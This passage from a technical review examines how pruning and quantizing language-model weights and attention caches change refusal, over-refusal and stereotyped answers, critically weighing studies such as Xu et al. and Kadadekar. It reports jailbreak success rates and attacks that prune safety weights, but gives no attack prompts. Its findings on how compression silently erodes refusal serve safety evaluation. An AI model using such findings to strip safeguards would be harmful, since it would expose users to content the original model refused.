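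Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-tuned model into a less safe one with the same architecture, rather than removing weights. They tested two such pairs of models, using up to 30 prompts per test that only the tuned model refused. Copying the MLP weights (the layers that process each token separately) transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. On AdvBench requests, the less safe model in the first pair gained 27 refusals out of 30 from the MLP weights and 10 from the attention weights. Copying the MLP weights also made that model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights made it refuse none.

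When Zong and colleagues copied four MLP layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusal in all six searches. Chhabra and Khalili found the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B at layer 12, so layers 8 to 11 may help produce it. In five of the six searches, copying more of the tuned model sometimes lowered refusal, so the effects of the copied layers did not simply add up. A pruning method that scores each weight separately would not account for such interactions.

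Hasan and colleagues found that pruning only the attention layers, up to 20% sparsity, left refusal intact or improved it, which fits the importance of the MLP weights. However, pruning shows which weights a model needs to refuse, whereas copying shows which are enough to bring refusal into another model.

Two other projects try to protect refusal from pruning. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that chooses which parts of the model to leave out for each prompt and keeps those important for refusal when the prompt looks adversarial. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the three models tested refused up to 50% more WildJailbreak requests than with the ordinary version of the method, for the same amount of computation. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, change the model before compression. During fine-tuning, they gradually remove the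 neurons that safety depends on and use preference training to rebuild refusal in other parts of the model. After this training, some attacks that prune safety weights succeeded up to 90% less often across four models. It might also help against ordinary pruning, which deletes weights without targeting refusal.

### Pruning away harmful replies

Pruning can also target the weights that contribute to harmful output. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) use a variant of Wanda to score each weight on a model's own harmful replies and on its safe ones. They remove the weights that matter much more for the harmful replies than for the safe ones, working through the model one component at a time until at least 3% of the weights are gone. The purpose is safety, since removing so few weights saves almost no memory.

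The next table gives the results before and after pruning with the more thorough of the two search methods. The harmful-reply column uses HarmBench, the over-refusal column uses the harmless prompts of JailbreakBench, and the last column is a general quality score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

| Model | Harmful replies (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
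| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit build | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The method works almost as well on the 8-bit version as on the original, so a user could apply it after quantization. It also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Mistral-7B, from 53.2% to 17.5% for GCG and from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. Quality scores fell by 9% to 13%, and the pruned Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, although Si and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal. A long safety prompt did better than pruning on two of the three measures, with no harmful replies and a quality score of 7.33, but it raised over-refusal to 59.7% and slowed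 every reply.

The way the method removes weights matters as much as the number it removes. Removing 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in a single pass left 11.2% of replies harmful and cut the quality score to 2.70. The step-by-step version took 41 minutes on hardware with 18 GB of memory, and a faster variant took under 8 minutes but gave slightly worse results.

Much of the gain comes from additional refusals. After pruning, Mistral-7B refused 93.2% of harmful prompts, up from 55.7%. The pruned model predicted the text of these prompts about as well as before, which suggests that pruning did not impair its ability to process them. It gave a much lower probability to the first token of a harmful reply and a higher probability to typical refusals. Pruning therefore seems to affect the early choice between complying and refusing, which rounding errors can also shift in either direction.

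Whether such pruning also removes the ability to write harmful replies may depend on how developers trained the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers deleted the weights tied to harmful output. In tests that forced replies to open compliantly, this raised refusal in safety-tuned models and lowered it in models without safety tuning. The researchers then disabled refusal in the pruned models. Llama's chat model and the versions of OLMo (an open model family) with preference training or reinforcement learning still produced less harmful output than before pruning, but Mistral's chat model and a version of OLMo with only supervised training did not. In models like these last two, pruning seems to reduce harmful output only while the model still refuses.

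## Quantizing the attention cache

Weight compression happens once, before anyone uses the model. A running model also needs memory for the conversation itself, and some programs compress that too. In each layer, the attention step computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To write a new token, the model computes a third list, the *query*, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and mixes their values accordingly:

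output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where *Q* is the query, *K* and *V* are the stored keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. The softmax turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them.

The cache grows by the same amount with every token. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion weights, has 32 layers, and each key and each value has 3,072 numbers. At 16 bits, one token takes

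2 × 32 × 3,072 × 2 bytes = 393,216 bytes,

or about 0.4 MB. A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore needs 1.6 GB. The weights take about 2.1 GB at 4.5 bits each, so after about 5,400 tokens the cache is larger than the quantized model. Storing it in 4 bits would cut the 1.6 GB to a little over 0.4 GB.

### How rounding the cache differs from rounding weights

Quantizing the attention cache introduces rounding error while the model runs, whereas a weight's rounding error is fixed when the weights are quantized. The cache error depends on the prompt and on what the model has written so far, so it cannot be measured by inspecting the model file.

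The choice of which numbers share a scale also matters more. A few positions in the keys, known as *outlier channels*, span a much wider range than the others. Suppose one outlier widens a key's range to run from −2 to 13. With 4 bits, the step is 1.0, so a channel whose values stay between −0.4 and 0.4 always rounds to zero and its information is lost. With its own scale, that channel would have a step of about 0.05. As with weights, a common compromise is to give each group of 64 neighbouring channels its own scale.

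### Lost refusals and refusal rates

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested how this rounding affects refusal in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets, including AdvBench, XSTest and a test of instruction following. The weights stayed at 16 bits. In most tests, they rounded the keys and values and immediately converted them back to ordinary numbers, which reproduces the error without saving memory. They labelled the replies with WildGuard, the classifier that Abbas and colleagues also used.

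Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. New refusals do not count. The table shows this share and the ordinary refusal rate for seven of the models on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 / 4 / 3 / 2 bits (%) | Original refusals lost at 4 / 3 bits (%) | Perplexity at 16 / 4 / 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 / 93.5 / 55.8 / 1.9 | 4.8 / 43.7 | 5.5 / 6.6 / 27.4 |
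| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 / 10.0 / 19.4 / 20.2 | 90.3 / 80.6 | 6.5 / 44,985 / 69,767 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 / 61.9 / 63.5 / 17.7 | 15.2 / 17.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 / 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 / 91.9 / 47.7 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 51.6 | 6.9 / 7.5 / 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 / 94.4 / 96.3 / 40.6 | 0.8 / 1.7 | 6.4 / 7.2 / 31.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 / 88.5 / 74.6 / 16.9 | 5.4 / 20.1 | 5.3 / 5.5 / 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 / 98.8 / 98.3 / 8.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 7.7 / 7.9 / 11.7 |

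Mistral-7B refused 322 of the 520 prompts with a 4-bit cache, compared with 328 for the original model. It lost 50 refusals but gained 44 on other prompts, a net change of −1.2 percentage points that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.6 in McNemar's test). Xu and colleagues present the model as a silent failure because the lost refusals were 15.2% of the original's, while perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. At 3 bits, the model refused slightly more often than the original. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, lost about 40 refusals at 4 bits and gained as many.

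At 3 bits, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Yi-1.5-9B had a net loss of refusals of 17 to 46 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B kept their refusals until 2 bits, as did the four models with 24 billion or more weights. Qwen-2.5-7B failed earliest, with damage visible at 6 bits. The breaking point can vary within a model family, since the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 lost only 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits.

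### What happened to Qwen-2.5-7B

The collapse of Qwen-2.5-7B probably affected its general abilities, not only refusal. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803, and the share of instruction-following prompts it got fully right had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. At 4 bits, the classifier labeled the model as refusing 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful prompts and 97.2% of XSTest's safe ones. A model that had only lost its caution would not refuse nearly all safe prompts. Many replies probably no longer made sense, which would make the classifier's labels for them largely meaningless.

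A human check by Xu and colleagues suggests otherwise. Annotators who counted gibberish as refusal found almost the same loss for this model, 90.5%. But the check covered only 200 replies from four models, and its figures cannot all be direct counts. The 1.0% loss it gives for one of the other models would alone require labels for at least 96 pairs of replies.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, independently tested the same Qwen model with a different cache quantizer. At 4 bits, the success rate of one jailbreak fell from 78% to 0% and that of another from 92% to 6%. At 8 bits, both rates hardly changed. The team interprets the 4-bit result as near-perfect resilience, but their judge model counted only fully harmful replies as successes, so a model that wrote nonsense would get the same low score. A general breakdown in the model's output would explain both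 the apparent loss of refusals in the other study and the apparent resistance to jailbreaks in this one.

### Eight-bit floating-point caches

The clearest loss of refusals at a commonly used setting comes from a test by Xu and colleagues using vLLM, which actually stored the cache in 8 bits. With a 16-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 AdvBench prompts. With the 8-bit floating-point format e5m2, it stopped refusing 30 of those 99 (30.3%, 95% interval 22.1 to 40.0) and still did not refuse the remaining prompt. With e4m3, another 8-bit format, it stopped refusing 7 of the 99 but did refuse the remaining prompt.

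Floating-point formats space their levels farther apart as numbers get larger. In e5m2, two of the eight bits set the position between one power of two and the next, so the only levels from 8 to 16 are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The e4m3 format uses three bits for this and has twice as many levels in that range. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels from −2 to 13 would be 0.06 apart. With evenly spaced 8-bit rounding, the same model lost one refusal out of 515 in simulation. The workshop version of *Alignment Collapse* therefore describes e5m2 as roughly 150 times worse, a ratio that depends on that single refusal.

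In a floating-point format, an outlier does not make the rounding of small channels coarser, so the 30 lost refusals must have another cause, perhaps the coarse rounding of the large values.

### Channels that carry refusal

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to which channels refusal depends on. If refusal depends on channels with small ranges, a shared scale rounds away much of their variation, and giving each channel its own scale should restore refusal. Separate scales should help little if refusal depends on the outlier channels, because their quantization step is already about as fine as it can be.

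The mathematics behind this is short. With *b* bits and a shared range *R*, the step is *R*/(2ᵇ − 1), and the average squared error grows with the square of the step. Giving a channel with range *R*ₖ its own scale therefore removes a share

1 − (*R*ₖ/*R*)²

of its squared error. For a channel a third as wide as the widest one, this comes to 89%. For the widest channel it is zero.

To test the idea, they first found each model's most sensitive layer by rounding the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, then rounded different sets of channels in that layer. In DeepSeek-7B, rounding all channels with one scale eliminated 16 of 48 refusals, while using separate scales eliminated only 2. Rounding everything except the top 5% of channels by size with one scale eliminated only 1, presumably because the outliers no longer set the scale. This fits the idea that outliers make a shared scale too coarse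 for the channels that matter.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, rounding the first layer with one scale eliminated 33 of 48 refusals, and rounding it with separate scales still eliminated 15. Rounding only the largest 5% of channels also eliminated 15, compared with 3 for a random 5%. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend partly on the outliers, although the caveat about meaningless replies also applies here.

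Two other results connect the damage to refusal. Rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the loss in eight of nine models. Xu and colleagues also found that the rounding error aligned with the refusal direction 8.2 times more strongly in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Kaya found that movement along the refusal direction predicted behaviour poorly when weights were rounded.

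*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a workshop paper by the same three researchers, attributes these differences to how developers trained the models after pretraining rather than to their architecture. The eleven models differ in architecture, pretraining data and safety tuning, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. Isolating the effect of safety tuning would require comparing several differently tuned versions of one pretrained model.

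### Choosing a repair

*Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR) is a score for choosing between repairs. It is the share of the loss in the most sensitive layer that separate scales prevent:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales)/(refusals lost with one scale).

For DeepSeek-7B this is 1 − 2/16, or 87.5%. The full procedure has four steps and takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time on at least 50 prompts and record the refusals lost.
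2. Count the layers in which more than 10% or 20% of refusals disappear, to see how widely the damage spreads.
3. Compute PCR for the most sensitive layer on 20 prompts, or more if the result is unclear.
4. If PCR is below 30%, keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. If it is above 70% and few layers are affected, give each group of 64 channels its own scale. In all other cases, combine the two.

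The next table shows the results for five models. The stated memory increases of 7% and 47% are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). They understate the actual increases because a 16-bit layer takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one. The 3% figure for grouped scales is correct only relative to a 16-bit cache. The last column gives the increase relative to the plain low-bit cache, assuming a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group.

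| Model and bit width | Repair | Refusals lost, before → after (%) | Extra memory, stated | Extra memory, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 → 1.9 | 7% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 → 6.9 | 47% | 203% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | groups of 64 | 51.6 → 7.6 | 3% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | groups of 64 | 91.8 → 2.7 | 3% | 25% |
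| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | groups of 64 | 15.2 → 7.3 | 3% | 13% |

The repairs work well even with the extra storage they need, except on Phi-3.5-mini, where the repaired "3-bit" cache averages 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache is smaller and lost only 0.6% of refusals. Protecting only five layers lowers the average to 5.0 bits but still lost about 17% of refusals, while a plain 4-bit cache is smaller and lost 4.8%. Grouped scales slowed Qwen-2.5-7B by less than 1%, so speed is not an obstacle.

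Whether PCR is needed to choose the repair is less clear. Xu and colleagues report correct predictions for all ten models in one test, but no model in the study had a main score below 50%, so they did not test the case in which separate scales should fail. Their choices of repair also do not always follow the thresholds. Yi-1.5-9B, with a score of 50.0%, received grouped scales alone, while Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 54.5% and 55.6%, received 16-bit layers. Twenty prompts can also be too few for a reliable score. When Xu and colleagues redrew the sample for Mistral-7B many times, the middle 90% of scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

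KIVI, an existing cache quantizer, gives each key channel its own scale. It cut the loss of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% without any diagnosis, and it did not increase the loss in any of the eight models tested. But at 2 bits, DeepSeek-7B still lost 66.4% of its refusals with KIVI, despite its high PCR score.

### Other ways to shrink the cache

Ma and colleagues tested jailbreaks on four models with about 7 billion weights each, using 50 AdvBench requests. Excluding Qwen, 4-bit and 8-bit caches lowered the jailbreaks' success rate in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 18 percentage points. Some of these attacks use text that a search program tuned against the uncompressed model. Almost any change to the computation may disrupt them, so the lower success rates do not show that the models became more cautious.

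Ma and colleagues also tested methods that drop or merge tokens in the cache. Dropping tokens mostly reduced the success of jailbreaks, probably because it sometimes discarded the harmful request itself. Merging raised the success rate of one jailbreak against Llama-2 from 0% to 34%. They attribute this to too much merging in the early layers, and a version that limits it brought the rate back to 0%. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) proposes another method for dropping tokens that takes refusal into account.

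### Phone-sized models

Of the models whose caches the two studies compressed, only Phi-3.5-mini has fewer than 7 billion weights. When its cache was quantized to evenly spaced levels, its refusal rate on AdvBench did not change at 8 bits and fell by 3.4 points at 4 bits. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate rose by 0.7 points at 8 bits and fell by 5.0 points at 4 bits. Models with 1 to 2 billion weights could be either more or less fragile.

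Xu and colleagues also kept all weights at 16 bits, but a phone would normally combine a compressed cache with 4-bit weights. The two errors could add up or partly overlap, as Prasad and Pal found for rounding and random sampling. Longer conversations, where a compressed cache saves the most memory, may not add much risk. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before the requests did not consistently increase the loss of refusals at 4 bits, though this test covered only Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

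## What accuracy scores miss, and which behaviours change most

People who compress a model usually check it with a capability test, such as a multiple-choice exam or a perplexity measurement, and assume that a build with a good score still refuses what the original refused. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B is a counterexample. Its perplexity rose by only 4%, but the share of jailbreak prompts it fulfilled fell by 10 percentage points. Larger comparisons show more clearly how often this happens and which behaviours change most.

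### Answers that flip while accuracy stays flat

The problem also affects ordinary benchmarks. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 and Yi chat models with their compressed versions. They counted *flips*, answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In their main comparison, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven tests, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ left almost all answers unchanged. When they pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda, flips on MMLU also rose steadily as they removed more weights, while accuracy barely changed.

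Flips, a form of churn, cancel in the accuracy score when as many answers improve as get worse. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to models being less confident in their wrong answers, so rounding changes those more easily. This helps make up for the wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. On MMLU, the average gap in probability between Llama-2-13B's two most probable options was 0.72 when its answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. With 4-bit AWQ, 6.0% of right answers and 14.6% of wrong ones changed. If the model got 500 of 1,000 questions right, 30 right answers would become wrong and 73 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 73, about 24, became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, although 54 answers would have flipped.

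Lost and gained refusals do not balance in this way. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the same two percentages apply. The model loses 57 refusals and gains 7, so its refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%. The real percentages may be much lower, because strong safety tuning gives refusals a wide margin, but a stable accuracy score is not evidence that they are lower.

Answers flip more often on some tasks than on others. At 4 bits, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On the GSM8K maths problems, 12% to 30% flipped in the 8-bit and 4-bit builds. A maths solution runs over many tokens, and a change in any of them can make the final answer wrong. If rounding had a 0.2% chance of causing such an error at each of 100 tokens, about 18% of solutions would go wrong.

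Dutta and colleagues also report that quantized models write worse answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 gave the original Llama-2-70B a score of 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench and its six quantized versions between 6.80 and 7.23. Dutta and colleagues read the replies and found the 4-bit version ignoring instructions, such as one to begin a story with a given sentence. All six score differences depend on a single score for the original, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. One 8-bit build of Llama-2-13B scored 0.35 points above its original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size in the 70B original's score could explain much of the gap.

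They recommend measuring how far a build has moved from its original, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the original and the build give to token *t*. On MMLU, its rank correlation with flips was 0.98. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Almeida Felicio found a similar link in 19 language models between flips and another distance between the two sets of probabilities. These measures can warn of churn, but they carry no information about its direction, so they cannot show whether a build refuses more or less than its original.

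### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

Sahil Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* directly tests whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests. It covers 51 combinations of model and format: a baseline for each of six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, 34 GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, 5 AWQ builds and 6 GPTQ builds. The main quality score is BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text using a language model's internal representations. Refusal is measured on AdvBench requests and, apparently, jailbreak prompts. All the losses in the table below are multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably covers 220 prompts.

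Kadadekar calls a build a *hidden danger* if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. If quality falls by more than 2 but no more than 5 points, the build is a *near-hidden danger*. Nine builds are hidden dangers and one is a near-hidden danger.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
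|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

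The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but no Q4_K_M builds. When a judge model labelled the replies, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points for Q4_K_M, compared with up to 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still does not consider Q4_K_M safe in general, and one of the six Q4_K_M builds fails the study's deployment rules.

The refusal figures in the table seem to come from keyword matching, and the first judge's labels show smaller losses in some cases. Under those labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B build in that format would fall below the 10-point threshold. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from the two methods differ by 65 points. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten builds.

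Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, which Kadadekar takes as a sign that the relationship differs between models. With six models, however, the signs would be mixed about 97% of the time even if quality and safety were unrelated. Either way, a good quality score would be a poor predictor of refusal.

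### Whether the software explains the losses

The largest losses may come partly from the software Kadadekar used to run the models. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp through Ollama, a program for using local models, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. The number of combinations allows only one baseline per model, probably the most precise GGUF file. For two models this seems to have been an 8-bit file, because Kadadekar counts only four Q8_0 builds but six of every lower GGUF type. The AWQ and GPTQ builds therefore probably differed from their baselines in software as well as in weights.

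Kadadekar does not say whether all these programs used the same chat template, the markers around the user's turn. Ollama normally adds a model's template automatically, while a script that uses AutoAWQ or AutoGPTQ has to add it explicitly. Chhabra and Khalili's sampling attack on the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat showed that leaving out the template can matter as much as any quantization.

Two patterns fit such a difference in set-up. First, AWQ and GPTQ round weights in different ways, but their losses differ by at most 7 points in each of the three models tested with both. Second, the quality scores of Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points. There is no obvious reason for rounding to improve a model's text that much, whereas a change in prompt format could easily alter the length and style of its replies. A second judge cannot detect this kind of error, because it labels the same replies.

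Llama-3.2-3B allows a direct comparison with another study. Kadadekar's AWQ build of this model lost 22.7 points of refusal. Kaya's AWQ build fulfilled 1.0 point more jailbreak prompts than the original, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 4.8. Several differences could explain the gap:

- Kaya ran the original and the AWQ build in the same program with the model's default chat template.
- The two builds came from different tools, which may have used different calibration text and settings.
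- Kaya used only jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, while Kadadekar's set included plain AdvBench requests.
- Kaya counted replies that did what the prompt asked. A reply that neither refuses nor helps lowers the refusal rate without raising this count.

Software and template seem most likely to be the main cause, because other tests of AWQ found much smaller losses. Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of Mistral-7B lost 1.7 points of safe replies, while Kadadekar's build lost 15.9 points of refusal. Prasad and Pal tested nine 4-bit AWQ builds, and attacks on seven of them succeeded no more often than attacks on the originals. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit originals alongside the AWQ and GPTQ builds to examine their activations. Running the refusal prompts on those originals, with the same template, would settle the question.

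The three GGUF builds in the table are better evidence, because they ran in the same program as their baselines. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to Q2_K raised its BERTScore by 2.4 points but lowered its refusal rate by 12.3 points. Even without the AWQ and GPTQ results, this shows that a good quality score is not enough to establish that a 2-bit build is safe.

### Internal probes and a refusal-wording index

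Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals. None separated the hidden dangers from the other builds, so a developer could not have used them to find the dangerous builds without reading replies.

| What the probe measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty about the first token | No difference between dangerous and other builds (*p* = 0.61) |
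| Similarity of the refusal direction to the original's | Cosine above 0.97 in every build, with no difference between groups (*p* = 0.61) |
| Change in the model's confidence in its answers | No difference (*p* of at least 0.79) |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts | About 1.4 times the error in other neurons, but equally in both groups (*p* = 0.98) |

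These results fit Kaya's finding that movement along the refusal direction predicts behaviour poorly. A missing chat template could also explain them, since the dangerous builds' weights would then be no more damaged than the other builds' weights.

Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI) combines four features of a build's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals spread over those openings, and their average length. For each build,

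RTSI = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄,

where *φᵢ* is the size of the change in feature *i* from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The weight *wᵢ* is proportional to the strength of the feature's correlation with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43, and Kadadekar classes anything from 0.40 up as high risk.

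With a cut-off of 0.10, the index marked 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk and flagged the other 22, including all ten dangerous ones, for a full safety test. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-off using the same 45 builds. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, though the features and cut-off stayed fixed and other builds of the same model remained in the data. The index also flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. If these ran with a different template, their scores may partly reflect that set-up. Kadadekar describes the index as a screen for this data set that needs recalibration elsewhere.

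The index saves less work than it seems to. To calculate it, a developer has to run both the original model and the compressed build on harmful prompts and identify the refusals, which is already most of the work of a direct test.

### Unequal effects on different decisions

Quantization might change some behaviours more because the original model made the decisions behind them by narrower margins, or because rounding disturbs those decisions more strongly. Wu and colleagues' study of sixteen models is relevant to both explanations. They propose that quantization shrinks margins, and *Sirius-Tiamat* describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. According to Kaya, Wu and colleagues also found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others.

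If this means that every margin shrinks by the same fraction *k*, the build's margin on a prompt is

*m̃* = (1 − *k*)*m* + *ε*,

where *m* is the original's margin and *ε* is random error with standard deviation *σ*. Shrinkage alone never changes a decision, because a smaller positive margin is still positive. Combined with an error, it makes changes more likely. A decision with a margin of 2*σ* flips 2.3% of the time without shrinkage and 8.1% of the time if its margin shrinks by 30%. If *k* also differs between kinds of decision, two behaviours with equal margins in the original can break at different rates.

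### New stereotyped answers by bit width

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured how a different trained behaviour, withholding judgement, changes with precision. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The text of each gives too little information to tell which of two people the question is about, so the correct answer is always "unknown". They quantized three chat models with mlx-lm and asked every question five times at a temperature of 0.3.

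The next table covers only questions to which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer. It shows the share of these that received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization, and the rise in perplexity on chat text.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
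| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Perplexity did not predict which model changed most. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity, but the share of questions it newly answered with a stereotype was about three times that of Qwen2.5-7B.

A question counts as changed if even one of its five answers is stereotyped, so some questions would count even if the original model were rerun with new random seeds. Rath and Maliakkal do not report such a rerun, which makes the small figures at 8 and 6 bits hard to interpret. At 3 bits, random sampling cannot be the main cause of the changes. Across all of Phi-3.5-mini's previously clean questions, 21.1% of questions changed and 19.5% of answers became stereotyped, so the changed questions must have received stereotyped answers about nine times out of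 ten. The same calculation gives similar figures for the other two models.

These counts include only changes towards stereotypes. At 3 bits, the new stereotyped answers alone would have raised the overall share by about 11 points, but it rose by about 7, from 17.5% to 24.2%. Answers to other questions must have changed in the opposite direction, offsetting roughly 4 points.

In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, and answers naming the other person rose by 6.6 points, from 6.1% to 12.7%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantized models fall back on stereotypes learned in pretraining. The averages fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the models lost part of their trained tendency to answer "unknown" and split the additional guesses almost evenly between the two people.

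### Open-ended stereotypes in eight languages

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared short safety tests with longer, open-ended answers from the same builds. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, in versions down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Every quantized build performed almost equally well on the short tests, refusing about 98% of directly harmful requests and about 33% of XSTest's harmless ones, and answering about 97% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly.

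For the open-ended test, Ferrara used requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish that allow a stereotype but don't require one. Claude Sonnet 5, an independent judge, found a stereotype in 23.8% of answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at one bit. A build can evidently pass the short tests and still produce stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers.

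These figures do not show that quantization causes the stereotypes. The independent judge's scores do not include the 16-bit original, which may volunteer them just as often. Even with 600 answers per build, the 3-point difference between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds could easily be due to chance. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, the rate rose steadily from 4.2% to 7.8%, but in a check on some of the answers, that judge's scores did not correlate with those of two independent judges. Ferrara therefore calls the rise with compression provisional. In the abstract, Ferrara is less cautious and describes increased bias as quantization's main side effect.

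The better evidence for a rise in bias comes from CEB, a second test with different prompts. When precision dropped from 4 to 2 bits, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% by the independent judge's labels and from 3.5% to 21.9% by Qwen3-8B's. With about 960 answers per build, chance cannot explain either increase, though this comparison also lacks the original model. Across five model families screened on the first test, no change between 8 and 2 bits was significant. Ferrara also cites Marcuzzi and colleagues (2026), who found that aggressive quantization slightly raised stereotyping in generated text but lowered toxicity.

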